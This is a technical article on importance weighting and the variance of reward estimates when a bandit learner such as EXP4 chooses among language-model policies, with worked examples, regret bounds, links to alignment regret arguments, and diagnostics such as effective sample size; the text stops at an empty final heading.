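# Variance of importance-weighted rewards when candidate policies are language models

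## Choosing among language models when only one answer is scored

Importance weighting is a statistical method for estimating how one source of random choices would have performed, using outcomes from another source. It multiplies each observed reward by the first source's probability of making that choice, divided by the second source's probability of making it. Choices that the second source rarely makes therefore get more weight when they occur. This can give the estimate high variance, because one observation can outweigh all the others when its probability under the second source is tiny. The problem is acute for language models because the probability of a passage is a product of many factors, most of them well below one.

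The problem arises when a learner has to find out which of several language models gives the best answers. The learner is a selection procedure; it does not change the models. It has N fixed models, the candidate policies, and meets a sequence of T prompts. Each round runs as follows:

1. A prompt arrives.
2. The learner picks candidate policy i with selection probability w_i, and that policy writes one answer.
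3. An overseer, who may be a person or an automated grader, gives this answer a reward r between 0 and 1.
4. The learner revises the selection probabilities in the light of the reward.

Nobody scores the answers that the other policies would have written. Over the whole run, the learner should do nearly as well as if it had used the best policy from the start.

Researchers in bandit theory have studied problems like this for decades. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines chooses one and sees only what that machine pays. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient. In bandit terms, a whole answer is an "action" or "arm", and a candidate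 policy is an "expert" whose advice the learner may follow.

A learner's task depends heavily on how much it sees in each round. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, contrasts an investor with a doctor. The investor learns the next day how every stock moved and can work out what any other portfolio would have earned, so he can judge all strategies without trying them. The doctor sees only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, so he has to give some patients treatments that look second-best in order to learn about them. A learner choosing among language models is in the doctor's position, because scoring all the alternatives would require the overseer to grade every text that any model could write.

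### Answers and their probabilities

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a complete answer y with tokens y_1, …, y_L is the product of these:

π_i(y) = π_i(y_1) · π_i(y_2 | y_1) · … · π_i(y_L | y_1, …, y_{L−1}).

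This is the sequence probability of y under policy i (the notation leaves out the prompt). The sequence probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so for a given prompt a language model is a probability distribution over answers. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) defines an expert as any source that supplies a probability for every action in every round, however it arrives at those probabilities, so a language model is an expert in exactly this sense.

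The number of actions, K, is unusually large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible answers of 100 tokens, or about 10^470. No learner can try them all, and the same long answer will hardly ever come up twice.

Suppose policies A and B answer every prompt with L = 100 tokens, each drawn independently as either 0 or 1. Policy A writes "1" with probability 0.6 and policy B with probability 0.4. There are K = 2^100 ≈ 1.3·10^30 possible answers, and the learner has T = 10,000 rounds.

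An answer containing s ones has probability 0.6^s · 0.4^(100−s) under A and 0.4^s · 0.6^(100−s) under B. An answer with 60 ones, the average number for A, has a probability of about 5.9·10^−30 under A and 1.8·10^−33 under B. Even A's most likely answer, a hundred ones, has a probability of only 6.5·10^−23, so whatever answer the learner shows was extremely unlikely beforehand. The two policies' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.5 on any one token, but over the whole answer with 60 ones, which has 20 more ones than zeros, they differ by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300.

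### Regret

Let ℓ_t(y) be the loss that answer y would receive in round t if the learner showed it, where loss is one minus reward, ℓ = 1 − r. The learner sees ℓ_t only at the answer y_t that it actually shows. Its regret after T rounds is its own total loss minus the total expected loss of the best candidate policy:

Regret = Σ_t ℓ_t(y_t) − min_i Σ_t Σ_y π_i(y) ℓ_t(y).

The inner sum over y averages over all the answers policy i might have written in that round. A regret of 200 after 10,000 rounds means the learner did worse than the best candidate by 0.02 per round on average. If regret grows more slowly than T, this gap shrinks towards zero.

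Averaging over a candidate's possible answers keeps luck out of the comparison. In an example from Seldin, a fair coin decides each action's loss, so no action is better than another. Yet after T rounds, the luckiest of N actions will have a total loss about √(½ T ln N) below the mean, or roughly 186 for 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds. A learner compared with that action would appear to have lost about 186 more than necessary, even though no other choices had a lower expected loss.

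Auer and colleagues assume nothing about where the rewards come from, and seek bounds that hold however an adversary sets them. This is useful for language models because prompts change over time and overseers are not always consistent. The only randomness is in the learner's draws of policies and answers. The classical bounds hold for the average over those draws, so bounding a single run requires further analysis.

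Regret compares the candidates only on the rounds that actually took place, a weakness that McMahan and Streeter (2009) describe in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. Suppose an expert gives perfect advice, but only if somebody has followed it exactly during the first few rounds. If nobody did, regret doesn't count the rewards that following it would have earned. The same can happen with a language model in a long conversation, where each answer shapes the next prompt. The problem mostly disappears for separate questions from separate users.

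People who work on the oversight of AI systems want regret bounds because, when no single mistake does much harm, a limit on total loss also limits total harm. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, made this a formal goal. Over T decisions, a model's total utility should be within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model, one that does what its overseers want, would have achieved. Here ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to overall utility, and k is the delay, in decisions, before a model trained on the latest data goes into use. The bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on the idea in a structured argument that an AI research agent inside a company would not cause serious harm. Their bound is O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the error rate that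 remains even after successful training. With k = 1, T = 10,000 and ε′ = 0.01, each term equals 100ρ, ignoring constants. For larger T, the term ρε′T dominates, and more rounds of learning do not reduce it. Buhl and colleagues think that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

Two cautions also apply to the choice among candidate policies. Regret counts only the losses that the overseer assigns, so a harmful answer with a good score adds nothing to it. Regret is also measured against the best candidate, so it can be low even if every candidate is bad. But the finite set of candidates has one advantage. Christiano concedes that the usual regret bound for gradient descent, the standard training method, requires a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have, and offers only a heuristic argument for them. A learner that chooses among finished models needs no such argument,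 because the theorems about expert advice treat each model as a given distribution and hold however complicated it is inside.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of wrong answers in its model of debate is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In each round, a proposer defends an answer to a yes-or-no question, a responder attacks it, and a judge whose standards the debaters do not know in advance gives a verdict. A round is irrefutable if the proposer has the right answer and arguments that no reply can defeat. Wrong answers can occur only in the other rounds. Exactly one debater loses each round, and the responder's regret leaves out the irrefutable rounds, which it could not have won. The two regrets therefore add up to the number of rounds that are not irrefutable.

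Minimising plain loss gives no such protection. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which debaters who are optimal for worst-case loss get at least a quarter of all rounds wrong on average, while debaters who are optimal for regret average at most 1.5 mistakes in total. They also construct an opposite case, in which regret-minimising opponents can be wrong in half of all rounds while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The inequality still holds there, but the regrets are too large for the bound to be useful.

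### The EXP4 algorithm

The standard algorithm for bandits with experts is EXP4, which Auer and colleagues introduced as the "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation using expert advice". The version below follows Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi in using losses, but replaces arms with answers. The learner gives each of the N candidate policies an initial weight w_i = 1/N and fixes a learning rate η > 0. Each round then has four steps.

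1. It forms the mixture Q(y) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y), the overall probability of producing answer y.
2. It draws an answer y from Q, shows it, and observes the loss ℓ = 1 − r.
3. It estimates the loss of every policy, including those that did not write the answer, as ρ_i · ℓ, where ρ_i = π_i(y)/Q(y) is the importance ratio.
4. It multiplies each w_i by exp(−η ρ_i ℓ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

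The learner can use the mixture Q without listing all 10^30 possible answers. To draw from Q, it picks a policy according to the selection probabilities and samples the answer to display from that policy. It then needs the value of Q only at that answer, which it computes using the sequence probability each of the N models assigns to the text. The learner therefore needs access to every model's token probabilities.

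The loss estimates use the score of one answer to inform the learner about every candidate policy. Policies that were more likely to write the answer are assigned more of its loss, in proportions that make each estimate correct on average. The exponential update accumulates these estimates, so after any number of rounds w_i is proportional to exp(−η × the total estimated loss of policy i). The learner therefore moves towards the policies with the lowest total estimated loss. A large η makes it move fast but also makes it react to noise.

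Suppose each answer in the running example is a single token. With both selection probabilities at 0.5, the mixture gives "1" a probability of 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.5. If the learner shows "1" and the overseer rejects it, then ℓ = 1, and the estimated loss is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for A and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B. With η = 0.1, A's selection probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.49. If the overseer had given full marks, both estimates would have been zero and the selection probabilities would not have changed. A's estimate of 1.2 is larger than any loss the overseer can assign, and estimates can vary more widely when answers are longer.

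The 2002 original uses rewards instead of losses and replaces the mixture with (1 − γ) Q(y) + γ/K, so with probability γ the learner ignores the experts and picks an action uniformly at random. With rewards, the exponent in the update is positive, and the proof relies on an inequality that holds only while the exponent is at most 1. The uniform term guarantees this because it prevents any estimated reward from exceeding K/γ. With losses, the exponent is never positive, so the matching inequality always holds and the average-regret proof doesn't need the uniform term. Omitting the term is useful for text, because a uniformly random answer from a language model's vocabulary is a string of unrelated word fragments, which few operators would want to show a user even occasionally.

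### The classical bound

With η = √(2 ln N / (KT)), the average regret of EXP4 is at most √(2KT ln N). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's printed theorem swaps N and K, but their proof gives the form here. Auer and colleagues had already proved a bound of the same order, √(KT ln N), for the original version of EXP4.

The bound depends on the number of candidates, N, only through its logarithm, so going from 2 policies to 1,000 raises it by a factor of about three. It grows with the square root of the number of actions, K, because the learner sees one reward instead of all of them. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2011) gives a regret of order √(T ln N) when the learner sees every reward, so a learner with bandit feedback needs K times as much experience for the same bound on average regret. Auer and colleagues recommend their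 bound for problems with few actions and a great many experts. An online shop with ten banners and a million rules for choosing between them would fit.

Text is the reverse case, with few experts and far too many actions to count. In the running example, the regret bound is about 1.3·10^17, but the total loss over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the guaranteed regret to 0.1 per round would take about 1.8·10^32 rounds. The theorem also prescribes a learning rate of about 10^−17, so an estimated loss would have to reach roughly 10^16 to change the selection probabilities noticeably.

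McMahan and Streeter found a milder form of the same problem in online advertising. For 10,000 possible advertisements, 1,000 experts and 100,000 rounds, they calculate that EXP4's bound on regret is 2.178 per round, even though the worst possible regret is 1. A cruder method lowers the bound to 0.689. The learner treats each expert as an arm, picks one to follow, and updates its estimate for only that expert.

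Applied to policies A and B, the crude method has a bound of √(2NT ln N), or about 167 over the 10,000 rounds, which is under 0.02 per round. Two candidates therefore present no difficulty, however long their answers are. But the bound grows quickly with more candidates, because N itself, and not just ln N, is now under the square root. For 1,000 candidates the bound is about 11,800, which is more than the number of rounds, so it again guarantees nothing. The crude method credits each answer only to the policy that wrote it, and so ignores that the answer carries some information about every policy that could have written it.

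EXP4 has the worse guarantee even though it uses the experts' recommendations, which ought to make the problem easier, as McMahan and Streeter also observe. This is because the proof by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi uses K as an upper bound on the average square of the estimated losses, and that bound has to hold for any set of experts, including experts that never recommend the same action. A and B can recommend the same action, since each can write any of the 2^100 answers.

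## Weighting an answer and weighting a policy

From each scored answer, EXP4 estimates the loss of every text that the learner might have shown. It then uses those estimates to calculate an estimate of each candidate policy's expected loss, which averages over everything that policy might have written. The two kinds of estimate are easy to confuse because Auer and colleagues compute them in consecutive steps. But only the estimates for single texts become very large when answers are long, and the selection probabilities depend only on the estimates for policies.

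### Two unbiased estimates

Let Y be the answer that the learner draws from the mixture Q. The per-answer estimate of the loss of a text y is

ℓ̂(y) = ℓ(y)/Q(y) if Y = y, and 0 if the learner shows any other text.

An estimate is unbiased if its average over the learner's random draws equals the quantity it estimates. The learner shows y with probability Q(y), so the average is Q(y) · ℓ(y)/Q(y) = ℓ(y). Dividing by Q(y) makes up for the rounds in which the learner shows something else and records a zero. EXP3, the corresponding algorithm for bandits without experts, adds up these estimates separately for each action, as Seldin describes.

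The per-policy estimate combines the per-answer estimates in the proportions in which policy i writes the texts:

L̂_i = Σ_y π_i(y) ℓ̂(y) = (π_i(Y)/Q(Y)) · ℓ(Y) = ρ_i ℓ(Y).

The sum collapses to one term because the per-answer estimate is zero for every text except Y. Its average is

E[L̂_i] = Σ_y Q(y) · (π_i(y)/Q(y)) · ℓ(y) = Σ_y π_i(y) ℓ(y),

which is policy i's true expected loss in that round. Q(y) cancels only if the learner has some chance of showing every text that policy i can write, and any positive selection probability w_i guarantees this. Both proofs work equally well with rewards in place of losses.

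### How much the estimates vary

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if it varies too much from round to round. Regret proofs usually measure this variation by the second moment, the average of the squared estimate. The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean.

For a single text y, the per-answer estimate has second moment Q(y) · (ℓ(y)/Q(y))² = ℓ(y)²/Q(y), which is huge when Q(y) is tiny. Averaging this over texts, with the learner's own probabilities Q(y) as weights, gives

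Σ_y Q(y) · ℓ(y)²/Q(y) = Σ_y ℓ(y)².

If every answer has a loss of 1, the sum equals K, or about 1.3·10^30 for policies A and B.

The per-policy estimate behaves differently. Losses are at most 1, so its second moment cannot exceed that of the ratio ρ_i alone, which is

E[ρ_i²] = Σ_y π_i(y)²/Q(y) = 1 + χ²(π_i‖Q).

Here χ²(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y)²/q(y) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when p and q are the same, and it grows when p often produces outputs that q rarely produces. Since the ratio p(y)/q(y) always has mean 1 under q, its variance is exactly this divergence. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to judge when old data is worth reusing. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) bounds the second moment of EXP4's estimates by the same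 sum, Σ_y p(y)²/q(y).

The ratio also has a ceiling. The mixture Q(y) is a sum of terms w_j π_j(y), none of them negative, and one of them is w_i π_i(y). Therefore Q(y) ≥ w_i π_i(y), and

ρ_i = π_i(y)/Q(y) ≤ 1/w_i.

Therefore, E[ρ_i²] ≤ (1/w_i) · E[ρ_i] = 1/w_i. This bound does not depend on the number of possible answers or their length. If A and B are each selected with probability 0.5, the second moment for each is at most 2.

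Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed creating such a ceiling deliberately by making the target distribution one component of the sampling mixture, with share λ, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. One of his simulations estimated the mean of a standard normal variable from 40 draws. When all the draws came from a normal distribution centred at 2.326, the mean squared error of the ordinary importance-weighted estimate was about 16. When a tenth of them came from the target, it fell to 0.096. Hesterberg found that the exact share mattered little as long as it was not close to zero. EXP4 doesn't need to add the target because every candidate is already a component of Q, but its ceiling likewise gives little protection when w_i is very small.

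### Why tiny probabilities do not make the estimate explode

A natural objection to using EXP4 with language models is that its estimates should become extremely large, because it divides the observed reward or loss by the answer's probability, and any long answer has a tiny probability.

The first premise is true. The second is true of the per-answer estimate, which does become very large. But the conclusion doesn't hold for the per-policy estimate that the learner uses for its update, because that estimate also includes the factor π_i(y). If Q(y) is tiny, π_i(y) must be tiny too, since it cannot exceed Q(y)/w_i. The table gives the estimates for three possible answers from A and B, when both selection probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 1.

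| Ones among the 100 tokens | Probability under A | Probability under B | Per-answer estimate | Per-policy estimate for A | Per-policy estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0·10^−31 | 1.0·10^−31 | 9.8·10^30 | 1 | 1 |
| 55 | 7.8·10^−31 | 1.3·10^−32 | 2.5·10^30 | 1.966 | 0.034 |
| 60 | 5.9·10^−30 | 1.8·10^−33 | 3.4·10^29 | 1.9994 | 0.0006 |

The K in the classical regret bound comes from a step in the proof that drops one of these tiny factors. The proof needs the average of ρ_i² over the candidates, which is Σ_i w_i π_i(y)² / Q(y)². Because no probability exceeds 1, Auer and colleagues can bound this average by replacing π_i(y)² with π_i(y). Without their uniform exploration term, the numerator then becomes Q(y), so the expression simplifies to 1/Q(y), and its average over the learner's draws is K. For an expert who always recommends the same one of ten banners, the step changes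 nothing, because the probability it replaces with 1 is already 1. For A's answer with 60 ones, it replaces a probability of 5.9·10^−30 with 1.

### The ratio and the author of the answer

The ratio also has a direct meaning. Let I be the policy that the learner picked. By Bayes' rule, the probability that policy i wrote the answer, given its text, is

P(I = i | Y = y) = w_i π_i(y)/Q(y), and so ρ_i = P(I = i | Y = y)/w_i.

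The ratio is the probability that policy i wrote the answer, given its text, divided by w_i, the probability before reading it. A ratio above 1 means that the text is evidence for policy i. The ratio cannot exceed 1/w_i because no probability can exceed 1.

This identity links EXP4 to a simpler estimate, which ignores the text and asks only which policy the learner picked:

S_i = ℓ(Y)/w_i if I = i, and 0 otherwise.

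It is the estimate behind the crude method of treating each candidate as an arm. Suppose we know the answer but not its author. The average of S_i is then P(I = i | Y) · ℓ(Y)/w_i, which is ρ_i ℓ(Y), so the per-policy estimate is the conditional expectation of the simpler one given the answer. The law of total variance gives

Var(S_i) = Var(ρ_i ℓ(Y)) + E[Var(S_i | Y)].

The last term is never negative, so EXP4's estimate never has the larger variance. Statisticians call this kind of improvement Rao–Blackwellization. It works because, once the answer is known, the random choice of which policy produced it adds only noise. *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2026) draws a similar contrast between importance sampling, which gives each sample a fixed weight, and rejection sampling, which in effect gives it a random weight of 0 or 1.

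The argument assumes that the loss depends only on the answer. If the overseer knows which model wrote each text and marks a favourite generously, EXP4 will credit some of that generosity to other candidates that could have written the same words. The simpler estimate doesn't spread the favouritism to other candidates, but still includes it in the favourite's result. Hiding each text's author from the overseer avoids both problems.

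### From identical policies to policies with nothing in common

Suppose first that all the candidates are identical. Then π_i(y) = Q(y) for every text, and every ratio is exactly 1. EXP4 correctly assigns each candidate the observed loss and leaves the selection probabilities unchanged. The simpler estimate performs badly here. With 1,000 identical candidates and equal selection probabilities, it assigns a loss of zero to 999 of them and a loss of up to 1,000 to the one the learner picked.

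At the other extreme, no two candidates can produce the same text. The answer then identifies the policy that produced it, so every ratio is either 0 or 1/w_i. The per-policy estimate and the simpler one are equal, and the second moment of the ratio reaches its maximum. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses the average of χ²(π_i‖Q) over the candidates, weighted by their selection probabilities. This average ranges from 0 when the policies are identical to N − 1 when no two have a text in common. Its maximum over all selection probabilities is the chi-squared capacity, which measures how much the candidates differ.

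Two candidates can have no answers in common for trivial reasons. Suppose that two models give the same advice, but one opens every answer with "Certainly" and the other never does. Importance weighting can't use one model's scores to estimate the other's reward, even if the overseer ignores the opening word. The ratio measures differences in wording, whether or not they affect the reward.

Policies A and B lie between the extremes. With equal selection probabilities, their ratios never exceed 2 at any answer length, but the second moment rises towards 2 as answers get longer. It is 1.04 for one-token answers, about 1.30 for ten tokens and about 1.93 for a hundred. The simpler ratio, which is 2 if the learner picked the policy and 0 if not, has a second moment of 2 at every length.

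The gain from sharing information therefore shrinks as answers get longer. *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020) expresses the gain as an effective number of samples, the total number divided by 1 + χ². If the learner collects 10,000 answers, half from each policy, the effective number for A is about 9,600 with one-token answers, 7,700 with ten tokens and 5,200 with a hundred, compared with the 5,000 answers that A wrote itself. B's answers add little to the estimate for A at a hundred tokens because it is usually clear which policy wrote an answer that long.

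The estimate from all the data does not always have a smaller variance than the plain average of a policy's own results, although Metelli and colleagues conclude that it does. Their proof compares only upper bounds on the two variances. If every answer receives the same loss, the plain average is exactly right, but the weighted estimate still varies with the ratios.

### The balance heuristic

Computer graphics researchers arrived at the same formula independently. Veach (1997), in *Multiple Importance Sampling*, wanted to calculate how a lamp's reflection looks on a glossy surface. A program can sample points on the lamp or the directions in which the surface reflects most light. The first method works well for small lamps and dull surfaces, and the second for large lamps and polished surfaces. Veach looked for a way to combine the two that would be reliable in every scene.

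One version of his problem matches a round of EXP4 exactly: the program picks one technique at random and takes one sample from it. In the terms used here, policy j writes Y, and the estimate for policy i is

β_j(Y) · π_i(Y) ℓ(Y) / (w_j π_j(Y)).

The weights β_1(y), …, β_N(y) must add up to one for each text, and β_j(y) must be zero wherever policy j cannot write y. Any such weights give an unbiased estimate. Some familiar methods differ only in this choice:

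- Setting β_i = 1 and all the others to zero gives the simpler estimate S_i.
- Setting β_j = w_j gives ℓ(Y) · π_i(Y)/π_j(Y), which divides by the probability under the policy that actually wrote the answer. This is valid only if every policy can write every text.
- Setting β_j(y) = w_j π_j(y)/Q(y) gives EXP4's per-policy estimate. Veach calls this choice the balance heuristic.

Veach shows that the balance heuristic is optimal when there is only one sample, and the reasoning from the previous section explains why. Given the text Y, the estimate averages to ρ_i ℓ(Y) over the policies that could have generated it, whatever the weights are, so any weights other than the balance heuristic's add noise to this value.

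Dividing by the author's own probability is an easy mistake to make, because the learner already has that number from generating the answer. If B writes an answer with 60 ones, this method gives A a ratio of about 3,300, while EXP4's ratio is just under 2. The ratio can also become very large whenever the answers come from a policy outside the mixture. *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (2015) includes a theorem that, with one sample from each component, dividing by the whole mixture never gives a larger variance than dividing by the density of the component that produced the sample.

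With several samples from each technique, the balance heuristic is no longer always the best choice. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, report Veach's remark that it can perform worse than other weightings when one technique is especially effective. They also show that with J techniques, the balance heuristic's variance is at most J times that of the best technique alone.

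### Computing the ratios

A learner should not compute sequence probabilities directly. An answer of 1,200 tokens from policy A typically has a probability of about 10^−351, which an ordinary 64-bit number cannot represent. The computer would round it to zero, and the ratio would become 0/0. The remedy is to add up the logarithms of the token probabilities and exponentiate only differences between policies:

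ρ_i = 1 / Σ_j w_j exp(log π_j(y) − log π_i(y)).

For the answer with 60 ones, the log-probabilities are −67.30 for A and −75.41 for B. The ratio for A is 1/(0.5 + 0.5 · e^−8.11), or 1.9994. Subtracting the largest log-probability from all of them first prevents overflow when a difference is too large to exponentiate directly.

The probabilities must come from the distributions the learner samples from. If the learner sharpens a model's distribution or cuts off unlikely tokens, the probabilities must include those changes. Models with different vocabularies divide the same text into different tokens. The exact probability of the text under each model is then the sum of the probabilities of every way of dividing it, and using only the standard division is an approximation.

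When a model talks with a user or uses a search engine, the transcript includes words that no candidate wrote. Metelli and colleagues point out that the probabilities of these words are factors under every policy and so cancel in the ratio. The learner therefore doesn't have to know, for example, how likely a user was to ask a particular follow-up question.

If a model produces long hidden reasoning before it answers, the probability of the visible answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that sum exactly. The learner can instead treat the reasoning and the answer as one text. The estimate remains unbiased and the ceiling of 1/w_i still holds, but the extra text makes it easier to tell which candidate wrote it, so the learner gets less information about the other candidates from each sample.

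The main computational work is scoring every displayed answer under every candidate. Scoring is much faster than writing because a transformer, the standard type of language model, can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but must write them one at a time. With N candidates, each round requires writing one answer and running N − 1 additional scoring passes.

Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, measured this overhead in a related setting, where three small language models propose reasoning steps for a larger one to check. The balance heuristic took 3% to 12% longer per step than equal weights, which need no extra scoring by the small models. The larger model and a separate reward model also ran at each step, so the added scoring was a small share of the total time. A learner with hundreds of candidates would spend a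 much larger share of its time on scoring.

Some commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. With these models, the learner has to use the simpler estimate S_i, which has the same ceiling of 1/w_i but requires only a record of which policy the learner picked.

If only some candidates' probabilities are available, the learner can combine the two methods. When a candidate in this group writes the answer, the learner divides by the group's part of the mixture, updates every member of the group, and records zero for the other candidates. When a candidate outside the group writes the answer, the learner uses the simpler estimate. The combined estimate is unbiased, and its variance lies between those of the two pure methods because the learner averages over the possible authors within the group but not outside it.

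## When the answers come from another policy

The ceiling of 1/w_i on the importance ratio no longer holds when the scored answers come from a policy other than the learner's own mixture. For example, an operator may have a year of graded answers from a retired model and want to estimate how a new candidate would have done on the same prompts, without paying for new grading. The answers may also come from the reference model the candidates were built from, or from an older copy of a model that has since been trained further. In each case, a behaviour policy μ generated the answers, and the ratio for candidate i is ρ_i = π_i(y)/μ(y). The estimate ρ_i ℓ(y) is still unbiased if μ can generate every answer that policy i can. But μ(y) can now be far smaller than π_i(y), which makes the ratio very large.

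### How the variance grows with length

Let u_t be the token ratio at position t, the candidate's probability for that token divided by μ's. The ratio for the whole answer is the product u_1 · u_2 · … · u_L. Each token ratio averages 1 when μ writes, and its square averages 1 + χ²_t, where χ²_t is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions for that token. If the token ratios are independent, the average of the product of their squares is the product of the averages, so

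E[ρ²] = ∏_t (1 + χ²_t) and Var(ρ) = ∏_t (1 + χ²_t) − 1.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, prove this formula for language model training, where μ is an earlier version of the model.

Real token ratios are not independent, because each one depends on the text so far, but E[ρ²] still grows exponentially with length if χ²_t is at least some δ > 0 at every position, whatever came before. Averaging the squared ratio over the last token, with the earlier tokens held fixed, gives a factor of at least 1 + δ. Repeating this for each earlier token shows that E[ρ²] is at least (1 + δ)^L.

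In the running example, suppose B writes all 10,000 answers while the learner judges A. The token ratio is 1.5 for a "1", which B writes with probability 0.4, and 2/3 for a "0", which B writes with probability 0.6. The squared ratio averages 0.4 · 2.25 + 0.6 · 0.444 = 7/6, so χ²_t = 1/6. For 100 tokens, the second moment is (7/6)^100, or about 5·10^6. The table compares this with the mixture, in which A and B each write half of the answers. The effective number is again 10,000 divided by the second moment.

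| Tokens per answer | Second moment, both write | Second moment, only B writes | Effective number, both write | Effective number, only B writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 9,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 4.67 | 7,700 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 1.93 | 5.0·10^6 | 5,200 | 0.002 |

When the per-token divergence χ²_t is small and constant across an answer of L tokens, the second moment is close to exp(L χ²_t), so it becomes a problem once L χ²_t exceeds about 1. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a per-token divergence of 0.001 gives a harmless second moment of 2.7, and a divergence of 0.01 gives about 21,000.

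Practitioners more often measure the difference between two models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). Its unit is the nat, and a log ratio of one nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7. The divergence of A from B is only 0.08 nats per token and 8.1 nats per answer, even though the variance is five million. The variance depends on a related quantity, the order-2 Rényi divergence D_2. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) give the formula Var(ρ) = exp(D_2) − 1 in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*. For independent tokens, D_2 adds up along the answer just as KL does. Here it totals 15.4 nats, and exponentiating that total gives the variance of five million.

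### Why the failure is hard to see

B's answers contain 40 ones on average, and an answer with 40 ones has a ratio of 1.5^−20, or 0.0003. Only 1.7% of B's answers have a ratio above 1. The ratio still averages exactly 1 because a few rare answers have very large ratios. More than half of the average comes from answers with at least 60 ones, and B writes such an answer about once in 23,500 answers. A log of 10,000 answers has a 35% chance of containing at least one.

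Suppose every answer has a loss of 1, so the correct estimate for A is also 1. About two out of three logs contain no answer with 60 or more ones. In those logs, the estimate averages 0.46 and the computed variance averages about 200. An analyst with such a log would report a loss of roughly 0.46 with a standard error of 0.14, but the true standard error is 22. A single answer with 65 ones would add 19 to the estimate.

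A bigger log improves the variance estimate only slowly. More than half of the true variance comes from answers with at least 77 ones, and B produces one of those about once in 18 trillion attempts, so an estimate from any realistic log would miss that part of the variance.

The estimate is also usually too low. If nearly every ratio is close to zero, the estimated loss is too, so a learner that picks the candidate with the lowest estimate will tend to favour the one that differs most from μ. With rewards instead of losses, the same candidate would have an estimated reward close to zero.

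Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this problem is general. A common practice is to collect data until the estimated variance falls below a threshold. They show that, with high probability, this will happen by a sample size that depends only on the threshold and not on the two distributions. They suggest the KL divergence as a more natural guide to the sample size.

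*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives necessary sample sizes from both divergences, of order exp(KL) and 1 + χ², and the two can differ greatly. For A and B they are about 3,300 and 5 million. The larger number reflects the mean squared error, which is dominated by rare, very large errors. The typical error can be moderate with much less data. With 10,000 answers from B, the root-mean-square error is 22, but the estimate from most logs is wrong by about half. Both errors are too large to choose between models whose average rewards differ by a few hundredths.

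### Effective sample size

The usual warning sign is the effective sample size, computed from the observed ratios ρ^(1), …, ρ^(n) of n answers:

ESS = (Σ_k ρ^(k))² / Σ_k (ρ^(k))².

The estimated effective sample size equals n when all the ratios are the same and approaches 1 when a single answer outweighs the rest. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that it is close to n/(1 + χ²) for very large n. In a typical log of 10,000 answers from B, it is about ten. This is low enough to indicate a problem, but still far above the true value of 0.002, which the formula cannot return because its result is never below 1.

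The number has become a standard diagnostic in reinforcement learning for language models. To save time, many systems have one group of machines write answers while another updates the model, so the answers come from a copy that is several updates old. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a similar lag arises when a system splits one large batch of answers into parts and updates the model after each part. In both cases, the older copy is the behaviour policy and the current model is the candidate.

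Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using answers up to ten updates old and capping whole-answer ratios at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed before the KL divergence between the two copies rose sharply and accuracy dropped. This order suggests, but does not prove, that a few heavily weighted answers were driving the updates. Better evidence is that training stayed stable, even with answers 128 updates old, when Huang and colleagues took smaller steps whenever the effective sample size fell. However, they also changed the reward baseline, so the smaller steps may not fully explain the stability.

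Stale answers can cause problems even when importance ratios are computed per token. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, using answers from a copy that kept its initial weights. By update 11, the effective sample size of the token ratios had fallen below half the batch. From then on, the model drifted away from one trained on fresh answers, and by update 30 the gap was 152 times the normal difference between two such runs. A calculation that treats log ratios as normally distributed had predicted that the effective sample size would reach half the batch at update 14. It did so earlier because the actual ratios had a heavier tail.

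### A log ratio of 142

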